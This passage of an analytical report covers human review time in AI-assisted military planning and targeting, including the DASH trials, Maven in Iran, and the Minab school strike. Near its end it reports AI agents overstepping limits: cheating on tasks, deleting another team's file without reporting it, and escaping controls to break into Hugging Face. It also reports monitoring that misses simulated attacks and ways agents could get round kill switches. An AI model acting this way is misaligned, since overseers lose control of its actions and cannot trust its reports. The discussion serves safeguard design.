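| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Broad settings, failed transponder, training | Would probably have saved the aircraft |
| F-18, 2003 | Not known | False track, misunderstood mode | Uncertain, as an added pause had failed |
| Futures market, 2010 | Seconds | Selling that fed on itself | Prices recovered after a halt |

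Extra time helped most when decision-makers could learn something new during it. Kennedy got new photographs and heard new objections. With more time, Petrov's radars would have shown no missiles, and the Tornado would have changed course. On the *Vincennes*, the crucial fact was already on a screen, and more minutes of shouting might only have made the officers more certain. Crowe recommended a simpler remedy, showing on the large shared display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

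More time to think also would not have corrected bad data or bad settings. The Patriot crew could have studied the missile symbol for ten minutes without learning that the software's criteria were too broad. They needed narrower criteria, the missing code or a working link to headquarters before the night began. In the Tornado's case, a delay would have hidden the faults, and the next aircraft might have flown a steadier course.

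Brzezinski's few minutes were enough because separate sensors could show that the computer was wrong. A leader who doubts an AI adviser gains much less from ten extra minutes if every report she can consult in that time has passed through that adviser.

### The bias in famous cases

People remember these cases because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they don't show how often hurried decisions fail. Hart and Goldwater's count includes the uneventful cases. Between January 1979 and June 1980, US warning officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, about two a week. Nearly all the alarms ended with the duty officers. Only four led to a threat assessment with more senior officers, and none reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president. Still, the count includes two serious false alarms in 18 months, which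 is too many to be reassuring.

The historical record is also biased by which documents governments have released. The American alarms are well known because officials released the documents, while the public learned about Petrov only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. There may be undisclosed Russian or Chinese cases in which an officer's doubts were mistaken, or in which no one had doubts.

A list of disasters caused by firing too soon also leaves out the times when firing worked and the disasters caused by waiting. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles did any damage. In May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf watched an Iraqi jet approach on radar and didn't fire. The jet fired two missiles, which killed 37 sailors. American commanders then received revised rules stressing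 that they didn't have to be shot at before they responded. Fourteen months after the attack, Rogers was thinking of the *Stark*, among other things, when he decided to fire on Flight 655.

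## Trials and wartime use of AI planning and targeting systems

The software on the *Vincennes* and in the Patriot batteries tracked aircraft and missiles that were already in the air. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software that writes attack plans, and in 2026 American forces used AI to help pick targets in a war against Iran. Officials have published figures on how fast these systems work, but almost nothing about how long people took to check the results.

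### The DASH trials of 2025

The Air Force tests AI planning tools at a training unit in Las Vegas, in two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a military team build tools alongside battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster in the first trial without adding mistakes.

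The DASH 2 trial in July 2025 was about matching weapons to targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. But the general who gave reporters these figures said not all of the software's plans would work. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

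The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true, because people's plans often fail too. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Developers can evidently fix such tools quickly, but without the change, about three in ten of this tool's recommendations were invalid.

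In the DASH 3 trial in September 2025, AI plans scored 97% for viability and human plans 48%. The trial required complete courses of action, including fuel, timing, routes and supporting aircraft, and British and Canadian officers took part as well as Americans. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the 97% was the best tool's score.

This comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best tool against what seems to be the human average, and the Air Force hasn't published the average for all seven teams' tools. The best tool's vendor had prepared the data in advance, and Richards and Arrington point out that a two-week event isn't a deployment. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Since the known mistakes in DASH 2 involved weather, the 97% doesn't show that developers had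 fixed them.

A plan is viable if it could work with the fuel and forces available, but it may still be a poor choice. So one officer could call some of the output "80% solutions" in a trial where the best tool scored 97% for viability. At that rate, if failures are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one of ten plans won't work.

The same officer, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began DASH 3 as a sceptic but came to trust the tools as she used them. Her trust may have been justified, but two weeks is a short time to discover a rare fault. If a tool fails 3% of the time, someone who examines 20 of its plans has a 54% chance of seeing no failures.

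### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several companies' tools in a larger trial called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia says in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but a week later could complete five or six in that time with the tool's help.

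That works out to about ten minutes per tasking, which is five or six times faster rather than 400. This is one captain's estimate, and his team had also had another week of practice. But his estimate covers the whole job, including the work people do, whereas the 400-fold figure covers only producing the plans. If the software took less than a minute, people probably accounted for most of the ten minutes.

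Linking tools can also multiply their errors. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and a mistake by any of them ruins the plan, only 73% of plans will be sound unless someone catches the mistakes. The Air Force has published no viability figures for MASH. Its officials told DefenseScoop that early results showed a significant increase in speed, but they were still analysing the data (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

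Another DASH trial followed in July, according to a photograph caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). In the article, Henley describes a scenario in which the rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may shoot, changed while the crew was working, but gives no results for it. The scenario is a useful test because software that has already written hundreds of plans must discard those that break the new rules.

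| Trial | People alone | With software | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | "On par" with people, but not all plans workable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | 1 tasking in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in that time | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Not published | Not published | None |

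These trials tested battle managers, who are much closer to console operators than to senior leaders. Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, compares a battle manager to a staff officer who packages options for a general, and he wants the computers to help produce the "highest quality menu of decisions". The published results don't cover what a general did with such a menu. Ohlund also wants trials to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be more like a general's decisions, but judges would find it harder to agree on a score.

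### Fifty hours of checking for one hour of output

In DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 30 seconds per solution, one person would need more than 50 hours to check one vendor's output, so keeping up with that tool would take more than 50 people working without a break.

Thirty seconds is an assumption, and it is probably too short to catch subtle mistakes. To notice that a sensor doesn't suit the weather, an officer has to look up the forecast and know what the sensor can do. At two minutes per solution, the check would take 200 hours.

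Nobody would read all 6,000 options. There were about 300 for each problem, and many may have differed only in a detail, such as which of two similar aircraft to send. If the software showed only its three top-ranked options for each problem, an officer could check all 60 in half an hour, but she would depend on the software's ranking.

Ranking can make some mistakes more common among the plans she sees. Suppose a tool ranks cheaper plans higher and doesn't account for weather. A plan with a sensor that can't see through cloud may look cheaper than one with a suitable sensor, so the tool will put the faulty plan near the top. A tool that is right about 90% of 6,000 plans could therefore be wrong much more often about the three it ranks highest.

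An officer could instead check a random sample. Checking a hundred solutions would take her 50 minutes, and if 30 of them failed, the tool's failure rate would probably be between 21% and 39%. She could reject the tool on that basis before an operation, but she still wouldn't know whether a particular plan was sound. Ordinary software can do some of the checking, such as confirming that each aircraft has enough fuel, but only for factors its programmers anticipated.

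### Gaza and the claim of 20 seconds

The best-known claim about wartime review times concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the article, officers often checked only that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

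The Israeli military rejected this account, saying Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. It denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm it met the legal requirements. But in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan lists Lavender among Israel's AI-assisted targeting systems.

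The 20 seconds may also cover only part of the process. An officer who confirmed a name in that time may not have been the one who located the target, estimated the civilian deaths or approved the bomb. Records of when each person opened and approved a file could settle much of the dispute, but the Israeli military hasn't released any.

If the officers' account is right, the army had time for longer checks. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take 6,167 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in about eight working days. A chance to strike a particular person may last only minutes, but analysts can check who that person is long before then, so the army itself would have caused most of the time shortage. The content of the check also matters, because an officer who confirms only that the target is male will miss any man marked by mistake.

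### Maven and the campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026, American forces began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. Their main targeting software was the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to find threats in drone video, which analysts had been watching for up to sixteen hours a day.

Maven now combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes officers planning strikes by clicking and dragging in one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and help work out the fuel and munitions for a strike.

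Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents, and that such models were far from being able to make targeting decisions. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The distinction between summarising and suggesting targets may not be sharp, since a summary can influence which sites an officer considers. But an officer who asks for a summary chooses its subject, while one who receives a list of suggested targets does not.

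Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, gave Congress the most detailed official figures. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and compress targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" across the Middle East command had fallen "from weeks to hours".

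These are separate measures, and Stanley defined neither. The first may cover a step that software can do alone, such as turning new intelligence into a proposed target. Synchronising targeting presumably involves many people agreeing on what to strike, in what order and with which aircraft. If so, only the figure in hours includes the time people take to agree. Neither figure shows how long a commander spent on a decision.

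The number of strikes isn't enough to work out how long people deliberated over each target. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One person approving them all without sleep would have had 86 seconds for each, but twenty people sharing the work would have had about 29 minutes. Staffs had also prepared many of the targets long before the war began.

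AI can also deliver urgent information faster. Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence on threats to an aircraft's crew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery 20 minutes earlier has more time to avoid it. Turning away because of a false warning usually does little harm, whereas attacking because of a false report about a target can kill people uninvolved in the war.

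There is little public evidence on how accurate Maven was in Iran. In 2024 Pentagon data cited by the Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures predate the war and may no longer hold. They also cover only the recognition of objects in images, and correctly recognising a building does not show who uses it.

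According to Stanley, Maven has more than 50,000 users and gives everyone from front-line operators to the President the same view, a "single-pane-of-glass". This reduces confusion about where forces are, but it could also remove independent sources like those that exposed the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980. If an analyst, a general and the President all consult Maven, they may agree only because they saw the same database entry.

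### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the campaign, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, recorded at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

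The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, so most of what the public knows comes from officials speaking anonymously. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officials thought human error was the likely cause. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed with its own sources that the inquiry pointed to an American strike and that the school had been on the target list.

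An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a tool with no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts in the target database that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software staff use to develop targets, and prompted them to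 verify the intelligence again.

If those sources are right, senior commanders overrode a correct software warning in the Minab case. This is rare evidence about commanders at that level, and it doesn't fit the usual fear that people trust machines too much. An alert takes seconds to read, but acting on it takes much longer. If 500 targets had stale intelligence and each needed an hour of an analyst's time, fifty analysts could have checked them all in ten hours. The United States chose when to attack, so it could have started those checks earlier or removed the unchecked targets from the first day's list.

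No published evidence shows that AI put the school on the list or recommended striking it. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target lists over decades. They say the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance, whereas the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Staff would also have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. In May, Klare still considered any role for AI at Minab unclear (*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). The public accounts don't establish whether Maven ranked the compound or passed on the outdated record.

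Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. A system that searched the web might have found the school in seconds, but one that read only the target database would have repeated the old label, with no sign of the analyst's note.

AI might also have contributed indirectly. Software that lets a staff prepare more strikes in a day increases the demand for targets, and using an old target list is a quick way to meet it. Nobody has shown that this happened at Minab, but more strikes mean more errors even if accuracy stays the same. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a campaign of 13,000 strikes will hit about 13 wrong targets.

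The inquiry has been slow. Cohen's sources said that by July the military still hadn't ordered the detailed review of intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that an independent inquiry had replaced it. The sources also said that US Central Command, which ran the war, let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry had learned from interviews, although that information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

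The Associated Press (2026) reported that after more than 120 days there was still no final official account of the killings at the Minab school. President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

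### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. The department says Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

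Agent Network can alert a commander to a problem before she asks about it, and so can influence when she starts thinking about it. An early alert can give her more time to decide, but if the system raises twelve matters an hour, she can spend an average of five minutes on each only if she does nothing else. Its designers must therefore decide what is important enough to interrupt her, and she may never hear about developments that fall below their threshold.

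The department promised "rigorous testing" during development and fielding, but the announcement contains no results and does not define the starting point for "within seconds". Agents could produce options seconds after a report enters a database and still be hours behind events if the report arrived late. The target database's entry for the school at Minab had been out of date for years, and scanning the database faster would not have corrected it.

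Critics have raised technical and managerial doubts. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that language models can't reliably perform tasks that need more computation than the models can do. This limit applies to a single short answer, but less to an agent that can work for longer or hand a calculation to other software. Doing either takes more time, though, so the argument is strongest against the claim that these tools can provide target options within seconds.

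Managing the agents looks harder. A Defense Department security official who didn't work on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge, and the article describes governing them all as nearly impossible. Stanley wrote in May that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had already deployed more than 60,000 agents. Examining each for an hour would take 30 people a full working year. Most of those agents probably do office work, but an agent that summarises supply reports may still affect a plan that reaches a commander.

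### The September hearing and the missing figures

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress in Washington that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was apparently the hearing listed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that examines human rights but doesn't write legislation.

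The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None was listed as a serving commander or Pentagon official, so the panel was less able to measure the danger than to explain it. The Commission also added the +972 article on Lavender to its record.

The Pentagon hasn't published how long commanders took to approve the targets that Maven helped produce, or how often they refused. Stanley's statement gives the number of strikes, users and agents, but not approval times or refusals. Directive 3000.09 doesn't address this gap because it covers weapons, not planning software.

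Investigators would learn only a little from an average review time. An average of ten minutes could mean that officers spent an hour on one target in ten and less than four and a half minutes on each of the others. Investigators would need the spread of review times for each type of target, and would need to know whether officers consulted anything outside Maven.

A refusal rate is just as easy to misread. If commanders refused 2% of recommendations and those were the only bad ones, their control was excellent, but if 10% were bad, they stopped at most a fifth of them. For readers to interpret the refusal rate, the Pentagon would also have to publish the system's error rate, which after Minab would have to include errors in the database the system uses.

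One military reason for secrecy is that an enemy who knew how quickly reviewers worked might try to overwhelm them with decoys. That reason is weaker for totals from strikes months earlier. It also doesn't explain why Congress, which can receive classified information, was still asking for the Minab findings in July. Kaine asked the defence secretary to explain by 14 August what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review follows.

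## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Neither the law of armed conflict nor Pentagon policy sets a minimum time for checking a machine's advice. In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, proposed requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Other proposals would change what leaders see, restrict what software can do before they decide, or give them a dependable way to stop it. The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from studies of drivers, students and online workers, so it applies only indirectly to generals and ministers.

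### A five-second minimum

The rule would apply by default to lethal decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which protects tanks by destroying rockets within milliseconds. Commanders could waive the rule when an operation required it. They could also demand longer reviews when many civilians live nearby, the type of target is easy to confuse with another, or the attack would be hard to reverse.

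ARI chose five seconds mainly because of studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. According to ARI's summary of these studies, drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of what is happening around them. That picture improves until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little.

Unlike a driver, who looks at the road itself, an officer approving a strike usually has to judge a claim about something she can't see. ARI imagines a naval officer whose screen gives 94% confidence that a fast boat is attacking an aircraft carrier's escorts. She has no time to ask whether the radio signal in the report came from the boat in the satellite picture. Five more seconds would let her read about 20 words, enough to understand what the machine recommended but not to trace the signal.

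ARI also cites combat studies in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe, and treats that delay as an upper limit on useful waiting. Those studies tested the effect of outdated positions. If the screen keeps updating while the officer thinks, a ten-second pause doesn't make the positions ten seconds old, so the studies don't show that a longer review does harm.

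Evidence on people who check machine advice suggests that the proposed five-second minimum is too short for most purposes. Rastogi's online workers always had at least ten seconds for each student, and at ten seconds they still accepted about half of the wrong predictions. ARI accepts that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little time, which it puts at less than ten seconds. The proposed minimum would also have allowed the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described in Gaza.

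The rule would still prevent some errors. An officer who approved a strike after one second would have four more to cancel it, and software couldn't fire the instant someone clicked. But under ARI's proposal the five seconds start when the recommendation arrives, so 40 targets recommended together could all be open to attack five seconds later, leaving the officer an eighth of a second for each. A stricter rule could require five seconds of one person's attention per target, which would limit that person to 720 targets an hour.

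### Longer pauses for acts that are hard to undo

A general choosing between a ferry and an inland road needs minutes to check each plan, and a prime minister may need hours to consult an ally. Most of what they approve isn't an attack, so a rule that applies only to lethal recommendations wouldn't cover it. A better minimum deliberation time for leaders would depend on how hard the act is to undo. Talbert argues for the same principle, proposing to slow irreversible decisions and let other parts of an attack run at machine speed. The times below are invented to illustrate such a scale.

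| Act | How far someone could undo it | Minimum pause |
|---|---|---|
| Search reports or draft a plan | Completely | None |
| Send fuel to the ferry | Within a few hours | 2 minutes |
| Commit the brigade to the crossing | Partly, at a growing cost | 10 minutes |
| Bomb a building chosen days earlier | Not at all | 1 hour |
| Send a convoy through a blockade | Ships can return, but the adversary may already have reacted | 6 hours |

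A staff can judge whether a pause is worthwhile by comparing the mistaken strikes it prevents with the targets it lets escape. Suppose that in every 100 proposed strikes, two are mistaken, and that a ten-minute check would catch one of the two but let five targets escape. The pause is worthwhile if the commander considers one mistaken strike worse than five lost targets. She might accept the loss of five parked trucks to avoid hitting a school, but not the loss of five launchers about to fire on a city. There was very little to lose from an hour's check on the compound at Minab, because buildings don't escape.

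People also need something to do during a pause. Rastogi's workers gained almost nothing from extra time on the machine's least confident predictions, perhaps because they had nothing new to look at. If the general must wait ten minutes before committing the brigade, an engineer should spend those minutes calling the ferry's crew.

Waivers could defeat the scheme, because nearly any operation can look urgent to the people running it. One remedy is to make the commander name the event that will end her time to decide, such as a turning tide or an approaching aircraft; the software being ready would not count. Pauses can also end by accident, as one did before the Patriot batteries shot down the F-18, so the officers who rely on a pause need to see on their screens whether it is still in force.

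### An enemy that doesn't pause

ARI concedes that if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, even a five-second minimum pause will put American forces at a disadvantage. But it argues that American systems already work with delays, because data often arrives late over poor links, and that Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The point about late data is weak, since a mandatory pause would add to that delay.

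A stronger reply is that the disadvantage depends on how long the decision takes. Five seconds is half of a ten-second engagement but less than 1% of a ten-minute one. ARI's exemptions cover many of the shortest engagements, so the rule would mostly slow decisions where five seconds hardly matters. Other work can also continue during a longer pause. If the brigade's crews check their vehicles while the general spends ten minutes on the plan, the brigade loses less than ten minutes.

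Acting quickly without checking can also help the enemy. Talbert describes public accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons. The deceived side reportedly lost about half its force, although the accounts give few details. A force that fires within seconds at whatever its software ranks highest would be easy to deceive in this way once the enemy learned how the ranking works.

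The objection still holds in some cases. The trading halt of 2010 stopped every futures trader at once, but a general who pauses can't be sure the enemy will pause too. If enemy guns can reach the ferry in ten minutes, she may lose the crossing by pausing for that long. She would do better to decide beforehand under what conditions the brigade should go, and use the few minutes she has to check whether those conditions hold.

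### What the leader sees, and when

Richard Farnell, a US Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, wants leaders to define the problem before anyone uses an AI tool. In his example, an adversary declares a three-day maritime exclusion zone around an island chain. The US president must decide whether to contest the zone, show a presence nearby without entering it, or stay out and apply pressure elsewhere. Farnell wants leaders to decide first which political aims are at stake, how much risk of escalation they accept, and what message they want to send to allies, the adversary and people in the region. A leader who just asks an AI for the best course of action skips those steps, and the answer may reflect the assumptions of a single military service.

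Farnell offers an argument and no data, but his proposal gets some support from experiments in which people answered before seeing an AI's advice. Writing down a first view protects mainly against framing, because the leader already has an opinion when she reads the adviser's wording. It also leaves a record, so if the general's written view changes after nearly every briefing, her chief of staff can ask what changed it and whether the reason was true.

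This safeguard takes a minute or two, and it can make a leader stubborn if she has no time to reconsider afterwards. It also fails if she has already absorbed the adviser's view. For example, if an AI sent her four alerts about the ferry overnight, it has helped to form the "first view" she writes down in the morning.

A leader who states her aims first still doesn't see the plans that the adviser has discarded. Talbert wants military doctrine to say when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. But a leader can properly check only a few plans. An adviser that has rejected 297 plans could instead list its reasons and how many plans each reason removed. Six reasons of 15 words each would take the general 23 seconds to read. She might notice that the adviser rejected 40 plans because they relied on an ally's ships, and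 ask a minister to telephone the ally.

The adviser would write that list, so somebody else has to test it. A staff officer could pick ten rejected plans at random after each exercise and spend two minutes on each. If one rejected plan in ten deserved the general's attention, the officer would have a 65% chance of finding at least one in those 20 minutes. The officer could do this when no decision was pending.

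Talbert would also hide the machine's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a judgement, so that the analyst doesn't rely on the score instead of thinking. The analyst would still see the recommendation first, and people in a hurry tend to keep the first answer they see. Hiding the score may also remove a useful warning. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, workers in Rastogi's study did somewhat better if a label showed its confidence. A leader who has stated her own view before seeing any plans has less need for the score to be hidden, and can see it along with the plans.

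Talbert's simplest proposal is that whoever authorises a strike must first explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now, and must wait if they can't do so plainly. A 20-word sentence takes nearly seven seconds to read aloud, which is longer than ARI's minimum. He would also make it as easy to question a recommendation as to accept it, because people will tend to approve if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five. He admits that people under pressure will find workarounds and that the sentence could become a ritual. That would happen quickly if the adviser drafted it, so leaders should have to say it in their own words.

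### Someone to argue against the plan

American practice already separates the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorises the strike. Talbert wants to preserve that separation when AI does much of the finding. Keeping the roles separate takes more people and more time, and he suggests that small units could use a brief break or a second check instead. For a senior leader, the nearest equivalent is a person or a second AI assigned to argue against the plan she favours.

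The value of such an opponent depends on where it gets its information. Suppose ten of an adviser's 100 plans contain a serious fault. An opponent that catches 80% of faults would leave two. But if six of the ten faults come from an outdated database that both of them use, the opponent will miss all six and catch 80% of the other four, which leaves about seven faulty plans. Buying the second AI from another company wouldn't fix this if it read the same database. Giving it other sources might, and so might using a human opponent who can check facts by telephone. Independent radars exposed the false nuclear alarms because they didn't share the source of the error.

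An opposing AI can also be too persuasive, because AI seems to persuade people more when it packs in many factual claims. If a leader has three minutes to hear objections, the AI could talk her out of a sound plan with 30 claims she can't check. Limiting each side to three claims, each with a source someone can consult, would reduce that danger but leave out minor objections that might prove important.

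Another risk is that people will treat the presence of an opposing AI as proof that everything has been checked. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. Officers may say it more often when there are two AIs.

### Separating advice from permission to act

An adviser can change a leader's choice by starting preparations, so a headquarters needs to separate permission to advise from permission to act. Well before any crisis, officers would list the steps an AI agent may take alone. A step belongs on the list only if someone could undo it before the decision window closes, it doesn't make other plans harder to carry out, and an adversary would be unlikely to notice it. Searching reports and drafting orders would qualify. Sending fuel trucks to the ferry wouldn't, because it delays the inland march, and neither would asking an ally's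 port about free berths.

Small steps can add up, so the list also needs a limit on their combined effect. The general might allow the agent to delay any plan still under consideration by a total of 15 minutes before it has to ask. People outside the military planning staff, such as diplomats, should also review the list, because they may recognise signals that planners would miss.

Writing these limits into an agent's instructions isn't enough. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage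 that several teams shared. It deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan averaged the results over 25 scenarios. The last column below shows the rates extrapolated to ten tasks, assuming the tasks are independent.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance of cheating at least once in ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
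| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% |

These rates don't transfer directly to a headquarters, where the tasks differ and only some kinds of cheating would break a limit on action. But an agent that keeps the brigade's plan on schedule by sending the fuel early would be making much the same mistake as the one that deleted the file. Even the best model's rate of 0.8% would matter, because an agent working on a campaign might do hundreds of tasks. At that rate, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

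Enforcement therefore has to come from something the agent can't change. The messaging system could reject any order to the fuel trucks unless an officer had approved it with a key the agent doesn't hold. Similar commercial products already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. An operator can use it to stop a single request, one agent or a company's whole account. The vendor says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

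Each blocked action produces a request for permission, and if requests arrive faster than an officer can read them, someone will soon be tempted to grant blanket approval. A headquarters can avoid this by giving the agent fewer tasks, or by adding to the list of permitted actions after a calm review. An agent could also get around the controls by persuading a person to carry out the blocked action for it. Technical controls can't prevent that, which is one reason to require the agent to submit its requests on a fixed form that leaves no space for arguments.

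### Halt time

If an agent does break a limit, the damage depends partly on halt time, the delay between an order to stop and the stop itself. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system for the company's own research computers that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

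In 35 seconds, an agent writing at GPT-6 Astra's standard speed of about 45 tokens per second would produce 1,575 tokens, or nearly 1,200 words. That is enough for 26 orders of 45 words each, which a person would need about five minutes to read. A hundred copies could write 2,600 orders in the same time. Agents have to wait for other software to respond, so the true number would often be lower.

Stopping an agent's output doesn't stop the actions it has already set in motion. If the agent has already ordered six fuel trucks to the ferry, the drivers will keep going until someone reaches them by radio. A headquarters should therefore measure halt time until the last truck has stopped, and should test it during exercises, because a figure from a supplier's data centre doesn't include the time needed to reach the drivers.

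Noticing the problem and deciding to intervene can take much longer than halting the agent. TechSpot reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the agent would run for an hour after detection, plus the 35 seconds needed to halt it.

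An hour may be fast enough in a research laboratory. OpenAI introduced the procedure after its agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, the company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The same procedure would be far too slow for a general with 26 minutes to decide. OpenAI's stated goal is to shut down severe cases automatically, which would remove the delay but leave people out of the decision to stop. Leaving people out of that decision matters less than leaving them out of a decision to attack, because someone can usually restart an agent.

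These safeguards don't help if the monitoring misses the problem, because a leader can't halt something nobody has noticed. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight every time. The nonprofit METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The simulated attacks were designed to be hard to spot, whereas an agent that sends fuel to the wrong place might not try to hide it.

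A different approach is to make permission expire. An agent's authority to send orders could end after ten minutes unless an officer renewed it, so the agent would stop if the officer was absent or too busy to respond. Under command by negation, by contrast, a subordinate can go ahead unless the officer objects. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related idea for hardware, in which AI chips would run only with a valid licence.

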